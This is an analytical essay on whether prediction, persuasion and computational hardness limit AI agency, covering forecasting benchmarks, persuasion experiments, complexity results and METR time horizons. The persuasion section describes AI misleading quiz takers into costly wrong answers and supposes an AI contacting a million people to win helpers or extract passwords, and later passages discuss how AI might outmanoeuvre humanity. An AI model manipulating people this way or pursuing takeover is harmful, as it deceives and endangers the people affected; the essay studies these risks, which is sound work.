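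In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best AI tested on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, by 0.017 Brier points. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute estimated that this gap equaled about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would close it in November 2026. By July 2026, a few months ahead of that projection, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

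The top system, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because looking up a lot of data helps with those questions. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. In August, the market scores were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

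Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better. (If teams do better, an individual superforecaster can't be at the limit of forecasting accuracy.) Good Judgment also suspects that the AI models rely on market prices, which ForecastBench includes in its market questions. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

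The last objection matters because an AI that copies a market has learned only what the traders already knew. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price given in the question. Among so many entries a few will do well by luck, and after correcting for this Dominus found none that clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, each scoring about five points better than the roughly 70.9 that copying the price would earn. But the superforecasters had the prices too, so copying alone doesn't explain how an AI caught up with them.

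The forecasting website Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts each time. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI "bots", which can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

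| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant. On the 99 questions both teams answered in the spring, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones, though there were few questions of each type. The professionals had more of an advantage individually. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

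In September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and that the contest covers only about four months. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Beyond a certain point, more money doesn't seem to have made the forecasts much more accurate.

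### Has the prediction failed?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, because the best AIs have so far only roughly matched humans. But they were clearly losing less than a year before they caught up, which should worry anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

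The next few seasons will be more informative. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the bots gained about 19 points on the professionals. At that pace they would have been several points ahead by the summer, but they gained only one point. The slowdown could reflect a limit near the human level or just bad luck, since with about a hundred questions the score can easily be off by several points.

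Human forecasters already use AI for research, and one who works at the AI start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats its AI like another professional whose opinion improves his own. If professionals keep adopting whatever AI does better, the gap between them and AI could stay near zero while both improve. To detect a limit on prediction, researchers would therefore have to check whether the best forecasts, whether made by people, AI or both, stop getting more accurate on equally difficult questions.

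Most of these contests ask whether something will happen. An agent making a plan needs to know what would happen if it acted, and AI seems to be worse at that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one party wins an election, how likely is a stock market crash?) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In late 2026, experts at the institute thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are now testing AIs on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

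Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one in September. Errors that keep going in the same direction can't be due to chance alone, so even the best forecasters probably had a lot of room to improve on this subject.

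### How much better can persuasion get?

Persuasion is easier to test than forecasting, because researchers can assign people at random to talk to different models. In the largest such study, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They measured how much the conversations changed people's agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, by comparing these people with others who had no such conversation.

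Each tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a thousand times the compute would add about five points. Training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, raising its effect by as much as 51 per cent. Changing its instructions raised the effect by as much as 27 per cent, and the best instruction was to give many facts and much evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average.

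When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, opinions shifted by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. That is a large change for one conversation. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and much of the effect had faded a month later. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people can ignore a chatbot that brings up politics.

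Extra size helped even less with written messages. In another 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models had an advantage mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic. The best models already did this almost every time, so persuasion seemed to be levelling off on this narrow task.

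The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg's much larger study is better evidence about the average benefit of personalisation, but neither study tested an AI that had interacted with someone for months.

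Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and none of this tests it directly. A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer. They paid 1,242 Americans to take a quiz in which either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, argued for a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed the AI's advice about 68 per cent of the time and the human's about 60 per cent. Those who followed bad advice lost money, and the AI was more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers as well as right ones.

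The human persuaders in the quiz earned a bonus for succeeding, but they were ordinary participants rather than trained salespeople or confidence tricksters. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interests, and getting people to do that is much easier than getting them to harm themselves knowingly. Still, the result counts against the idea that ordinary people already persuade almost as well as possible, and the AI was far weaker than those of late 2026.

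Average effects are also a poor measure of danger. A fraudster doesn't need to convince the average person, and someone trying to steal a password needs only one employee to give it away. If an AI contacted a million people and only one in ten thousand did what it asked, it would have a hundred helpers. Human fraudsters already work this way, but an AI could hold a million conversations at once.

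### Acting without predicting

Even if AI never predicts events much better than the best humans, its agency could keep growing, because people often control things they can't predict. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where the broom will be in a minute, but can keep it upright by moving that hand whenever the broom starts to tip.

The same mathematics that makes chaos unpredictable shows how correction works. Suppose a deviation from the plan grows by a factor *g* each day, and the agent then removes a share *c* of it. By the next day, the deviation will be

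*g* × (1 − *c*) × today's deviation

plus any new disturbance. If deviations double every two days, *g* is about 1.41. The agent can then stay on course indefinitely by removing a bit more than 30 per cent of the deviation each day, even though it couldn't predict where it would end up in a month without corrections. Faster thinking helps here, because an agent that responds sooner has smaller deviations to correct.

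Chaos can even make control easier, since a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used small manoeuvres to set up repeated passes of the Moon, which let it send an old satellite to a comet using very little fuel. John von Neumann hoped to do something similar with the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled him saying that computers would let people predict the stable parts of the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. Nobody has managed this, because it would take extremely fine measurements and ways to push the air in very many places.

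Control also fails when a mistake is too big to correct or when the agent has no means of correcting it. It is harder still against an opponent, such as a rival company or army, that watches what the agent does and responds. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that governments and firms will use AI systems to predict each other, and that this competition will make consensus about the future unlikely. An AI that is good at predicting people might have much more trouble predicting people who are using another AI.

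A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on predicting the details. Nobody knows how much rain will fall on a particular farm next June, but a farmer can install irrigation instead of relying on a forecast. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make a related point. A spectator who can't predict any of a strong program's moves can still predict that it will beat a human. The program can't predict exactly what its opponent will do either, but it picks positions that are good against most replies. Such plans may require more resources than a plan that relies on an exact forecast, as irrigation does, so better prediction would still be useful.

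Another way around irreducible error is to get more information. An AI that read a government's internal messages could learn what the government was about to announce without a theory of politics. But getting such information requires access and often time, and some facts don't exist yet, such as the decision of a voter who hasn't made up her mind.

A forecaster who is only slightly better than everyone else can profit by using the advantage many times. If bets are independent, someone who wins 51 per cent of even-money bets has only about a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 bets, but about a 98 per cent chance after 10,000. Machines are well suited to making many forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes.

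A developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped, but gains from hundreds of small bets a week can add up quickly. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor in the next seven months, he said no. His AI had already taken most of the easy money, and other people's AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

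## Do computationally hard problems stay out of reach of a smarter mind?

An agent can have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out what to do, because there are too many possible plans to check. Suppose each step of a plan offers ten options. There are ten plans of one step, a hundred of two steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer that can check a trillion plans looks 12 steps ahead, and one with a thousand times the compute looks only 15 steps ahead. In general, with *b* options at each step, an agent that can check *C* plans reaches a depth of

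depth = log *C* / log *b*

If success rises in proportion to how many steps ahead an agent can see, agency grows with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount of agency, so returns diminish but agency never reaches a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that rate, the agent would see one step further every year.

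Many problems are much easier than this. The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve with 10¹⁸ operations, and with a thousand times as many, for different rates at which the work grows with the problem's size *n*.

| Operations needed | Largest *n* with 10¹⁸ operations | Largest *n* with 10²¹ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *n*² | 1 billion | 32 billion |
| *n*³ | 1 million | 10 million |
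| 2^√*n* | about 3,600 | about 4,900 |
| 2^*n* | 59 | 69 |

Even in the last row, an agent can do better by improving its judgement. If it can tell at a glance that seven of the ten options at each step are bad, it has only three to follow up, and the same trillion checks take it 25 steps ahead instead of 12. A thousand times more compute would have added only three steps. But the agent may sometimes throw away the best option.

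### What chess programs gained from more compute

Chess programs have used both methods. A player has about 30 possible moves in a typical position, but a program doesn't need to follow them all. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case this lets it look twice as far ahead with the same compute, without missing anything.

In 1982 Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against one another. They searched from four to nine half-moves ahead (a half-move is a move by one side). Searching a fifth half-move ahead added more than 300 rating points, but searching a ninth added only about 120. Each extra half-move took five or six times as much computation, so the gain per doubling of computation fell from roughly 130 points to roughly 50.

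The gain has to shrink further near perfect play, because two perfect players would always get the same result, probably a draw. Suppose a program wins 2 per cent of its games against an older version and draws the rest. It scores 51 per cent, which puts it only 7 rating points ahead.

When a program is further from perfect play, a gain of 60 rating points multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.4, because ratings are logarithmic. If it gains 60 points from every doubling of compute, its rating grows with the logarithm of compute but its odds grow with the square root, so a hundred times the compute improves its odds tenfold.

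Much of the progress came from better evaluation, the program's estimate of how good a position is. In 2018 DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network for evaluation, and the program played much better even though it examined fewer positions per second.

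AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialised chips. It needed this training only once and could use the result in every later game. Measuring only how much a program gains from searching longer on each move therefore misses much of what compute can do.

### Is designing machines like playing chess?

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the chess record to question I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Writing for the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, he showed that computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. He thought it very plausible that designing machines works in the same way, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only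 linear gains in its ability to design a successor. If *I* is intelligence, then

rate of growth of *I* = constant × log *I*

and after a time *T*, intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Between *T* = 1,000 and *T* = 10,000 it grows about 13-fold, compared with tenfold for growth in a straight line. Felten concluded that there would be no explosion in this case. But there would be no levelling off either, since the curve bends slightly upwards.

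The comparison has a weakness. In Felten's example, programmers designed the better machines, and he says they improved their algorithms exponentially. They didn't become exponentially smarter over those 30 years, though there were more of them and they had faster computers. So the chess record suggests diminishing returns to compute in playing chess, but it doesn't suggest the same for designing chess programs.

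The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a more pessimistic argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposes that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of effort, and that a team with an intelligence of 1 somehow builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI can put in two units of effort, so it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of its own.

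Gwern replies that the AI could get 100 per cent of its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computation. Under his own rule, a mind of intelligence 4 takes 16 units of effort, so the AI could design one by working eight times as long or running eight copies of itself. Progress then takes more time or hardware, but each generation need not be less intelligent than the last.

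### Goals too broad to compute

Heylighen argues that no physical computer could work out the best way to pursue a goal. With about 30 moves on each of 60 turns, he counts 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games of chess, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts. In the real world there isn't even a fixed list of moves. An AI determined to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think of termites, blackouts and nesting birds, and then of how its remedies interact. If it replaces wood with metal to stop the termites, it has to deal with rust. AI researchers call the difficulty of anticipating all such complications the frame problem.

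But machines, like people, can succeed with imperfect plans. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ games, and language models write good answers without comparing 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb reduce the search, and that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by choosing only the next few plausible words at a time.

He thinks the problem gets worse when an AI seeks something as open-ended as power or resources. But in practice, resources reduce how much an agent has to foresee. A farmer with irrigation has less need to predict the rain, and a company with cash in the bank can better cope with a fire, lawsuit or strike that nobody predicted.

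Heylighen also argues that an agent can pick out what is relevant only if it has many values, learned from evolution or from human writing, and that devotion to one goal would destroy this ability. AlphaZero is a counterexample in the small world of board games. Given only the rules and the goal of winning, it learned which features of a position matter. He could fairly answer that it had millions of practice games with clear results, whereas nobody can practise taking over a country millions of times. But an AI could also learn what usually matters from human writing and use that knowledge for aims the writers would hate, as a spy uses knowledge of local customs.

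Wolfram's version of this difficulty is computational irreducibility, which means that for many systems, the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. But he argues that every such system has "pockets of reducibility", features that a mind can work out by a shortcut. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without following every atom in the Moon. Wolfram sees science as the discovery of more of these pockets, and suggests that a bigger brain might hold more of them in mind at once. Nobody knows how many useful pockets remain, so we can't tell from his account whether a smarter mind would soon run out of them.

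### Ways round a hard problem

Computer scientists put a problem in the class NP if a proposed answer is quick to check, even though finding one may take far longer. One of the hardest problems in the class is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. According to the argument against powerful AI that Gwern sets out, most important tasks are at least this hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. The rewards would also be only slightly larger, and would never add up to much.

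The first claim relies on results about the worst case, but most real cases are easier. A common way to plan is to translate the task into logical conditions that must all hold, then have a program search for a solution. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in under 15 seconds, not counting the translation. Checking every combination would have been hopeless, but real planning problems have regularities that a program can use.

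A nearly perfect answer is also usually good enough. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, researchers had shown by June that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a saving of less than 0.01%, which would be too small to matter to a delivery company. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, to prove that no shorter route existed.

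An agent can sometimes change a hard problem instead of solving it. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse whose owner puts lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always locate themselves without needing to see as well as people do.

Gwern also argues, less convincingly, that better code and more computers could let one agent handle problems several times larger than another can. This is true when the work grows as *n*² or *n*³. When the work doubles with every extra item, a thousandfold advantage adds only ten items, as the last row of the table shows. For these tasks, an AI would have to rely on approximation or change the problem.

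Small advantages can bring large rewards when agents compete. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with Komodo, a chess program rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo about 94 per cent of the points. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Neither player comes close to searching the astronomical number of possible games. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem efficiently to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

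### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

All of these replies accept that some problems are exponentially hard in the worst case. 3-SAT, the best-known problem thought to be that hard, turned out not to be. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes 3-SAT as a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. A rule might require that switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

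Researchers had found methods much faster than trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this exponential growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*), for some fixed δ greater than zero. A strong version adds that δ approaches 1 as the rules are allowed to mention more switches, so trying every setting becomes almost the best method. Researchers used the two hypotheses to show that hundreds of other problems are hard.

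In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms, for rules of any fixed length, as

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which is what the hypothesis said could never happen.

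One of OpenAI's methods, which counts the settings that obey every rule, works by changing the problem. Counting would be easier if the switches fell into separate groups, since two groups of 50 have only 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings to try instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the algorithm uses a "dial", *T*, to alter the rules until they do. Dias and Lima illustrate this with three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on.

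1. Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but the algorithm doesn't know this yet.
2. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend of (1 − *T*) parts switch 2 and *T* parts switch 3. The count then becomes a number that depends on *T* and follows a straight line.
3. At *T* = 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. The first two switches have three good settings and the third has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
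4. The slope of the line at that point is −2. Going back to *T* = 0, the original puzzle, gives 3 + 2 = 5.

With more switches, the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs a lot of extra work to handle the links between teams that it can't cut.

A subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow to use. For puzzles with only a few rules per switch, OpenAI proved a slightly better bound, with an exponent proportional to *n*/√log *n*. Even if the hidden constant were 1, a puzzle with a million switches would take about 2^270,000 steps. The real constants are far worse. Dias and Lima calculate that for puzzles of this kind, OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for any computer to write down.

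Anthropic's algorithm is slightly closer to being useful. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved it and estimated how large a puzzle must be before it beats the best existing methods. For counting solutions to puzzles with one rule per switch, the answer is about 2⁴²⁰ rules, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, it is about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm with the same basic structure could help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 switches, so fixing the details won't make it practical. Neither OpenAI's algorithm nor Anthropic's is meant to be run, according to the OpenAI and Anthropic papers.

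The theory has also changed less than one might expect. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out any algorithm whose exponent is *n* to a fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithms don't violate it, and most of the old results about other hard problems still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can be substantially faster than trying every setting when the rules may be of any length.

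Some problems become subexponential along with 3-SAT. One is to find the fewest crossroads at which to post guards so that every street has a guard at one end or both. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains, however, that if the guarded crossroads must also form a single connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* switches for *n* crossroads, and the extra switches add back all the time the new algorithms save.

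The refutation weakens any argument that a problem must be hard because nobody has found a fast method. Experts had relied on the refuted hypothesis for more than 25 years, although one of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, publicly doubted it. But the AI models that overturned it moved the limit only from exponential to almost exponential. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

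### A barrier for every mind

A month later AI proved that one suspected barrier is real. The determinant and the permanent are two calculations on a square table of numbers that look almost the same. For a table with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. The determinant has a shortcut because its minus signs make most of the work cancel out. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

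OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. Root.cz's Czech article *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI published the exact limit for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables a day later, a number of steps that grows as *n*^2.25. A smarter mind can't get past either limit, though a different kind of calculation might.

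Even a proven barrier may not stop anyone from getting what they want. If a table records which of *n* workers can do which of *n* jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a suitable job. An employer needs only one, and a computer can find it quickly. Someone who did want the number could estimate it as closely as they liked in reasonable time, using a randomised method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2001.

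The most famous question of this kind, whether P equals NP, is still open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If P equaled NP, every answer that can be checked within such a time could also be found within such a time. Most experts expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Root.cz reports that after the November results Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off.

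Hard problems matter most for agency when somebody chooses them to keep others out, as the designers of encryption do. They try to make every case hard, not just the worst one, and a key that is nearly right is useless. But an attacker can still get the messages without solving the mathematical problem that protects them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed, as Gwern recounts, that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped the private cables between data centres and obtained keys by legal order.

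## What has more computing power bought AI systems so far?

Complexity theory sets limits on what compute can do, and developers have been finding out by experiment what it does well within them. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in all. Nobody could scale up a guppy's or a person's brain that much, so AI provides the most direct evidence about what a mind gains from more compute.

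### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, is low when it gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. As compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 training runs. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 and got

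loss = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. If developers balance *N* and *D* well, the sum of the last two terms, which is the avoidable error, shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.178). Ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 49 times the compute.

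| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 10.0 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 8.5 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 7.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| No limit | 1.82 | 6.2 |

The last column converts the loss into a number of equally likely options. A model with a loss of 2.31 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten. The largest experiments behind the fit used around 10²² operations, so the lower rows are extrapolations. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted progress well over limited ranges, but that simple laws sometimes break down.

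This is saturation in the strict sense, since no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.82. The remaining error is irreducible because most sentences could have continued in several ways, and no reader can know in advance which one the writer chose.

Ability may keep growing even as the average loss levels off, because very few tokens depend on hard thinking. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a difficult problem, and a better model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 50 to 99 per cent. The average loss falls by only 0.0007, about 2 per cent of the drop between the table's last two training runs. Developers can use a scaling law to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but not which problems it will be able to solve.

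### Thinking longer, and better algorithms

Developers train a model once, but they can also use more compute each time it answers. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. OpenAI's charts showed that each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose by about the same amount, whether the extra compute went into training or into answering.

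Better algorithms also raise effective compute, possibly by more than the threefold a year mentioned earlier, since Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of sixfold. Together with better chips and price competition, they have lowered the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fivefold to thirteenfold a year since 2023, depending on the estimate. Even if costs fell only fourfold a year, a job that takes a billion dollars' worth of compute today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

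### From reliable steps to long tasks

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal for long tasks, as in the earlier example of the 100-step plan. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, which is 50 per cent when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p* ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *p*)

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has even odds of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same odds of finishing 693 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish at those odds, however small the error rate already is.

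Akshit Sinha and colleagues made and tested this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a plan and all the necessary facts, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more steps, even when the smaller ones got single steps right almost every time. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

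METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures task length on more realistic work. It pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has each AI model attempt every task several times, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and put the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's later estimates:

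| Model | Released | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling slightly faster than every five months. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's longest tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

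Task length has grown much faster than the scaling law alone would suggest. If an agent's errors per step fell only as fast as the avoidable part of the loss, a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute would make the tasks it can complete about 50 per cent longer each year. METR's original trend was a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimates about tenfold a year since 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, threefold growth would mean that task length rises roughly with the square root of compute, and tenfold growth would mean that it rises in proportion to compute, with no diminishing returns.

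Much of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It teaches skills that models learn poorly from predicting text, such as noticing and fixing mistakes. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the compute budget and developers can no longer expand it as quickly.

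Reliability per step also explains less than the formula suggests. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, a model that finishes tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time would finish tasks of about 93 minutes 80 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the actual figure for that model was 27 minutes. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Many of its failures therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all, where making fewer random slips wouldn't help.

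### How much do time horizons measure?

Critics of METR's graph mostly accept the trend but dispute what the graph measures. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, and points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data for 95 or 99 per cent. METR replies that it would need many more tasks to measure 99 per cent, and expects a similar trend there because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are so alike.

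The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a program marks every answer, few tasks punish a mistake, and none involves dealing with other agents. METR acknowledges these differences, and says that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, but from very different starting points. METR now expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

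Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and real work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares the length of tasks that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. On METR's tasks, that length is about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On real tasks that OpenAI staff gave to the company's models, it is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at Google it is about nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

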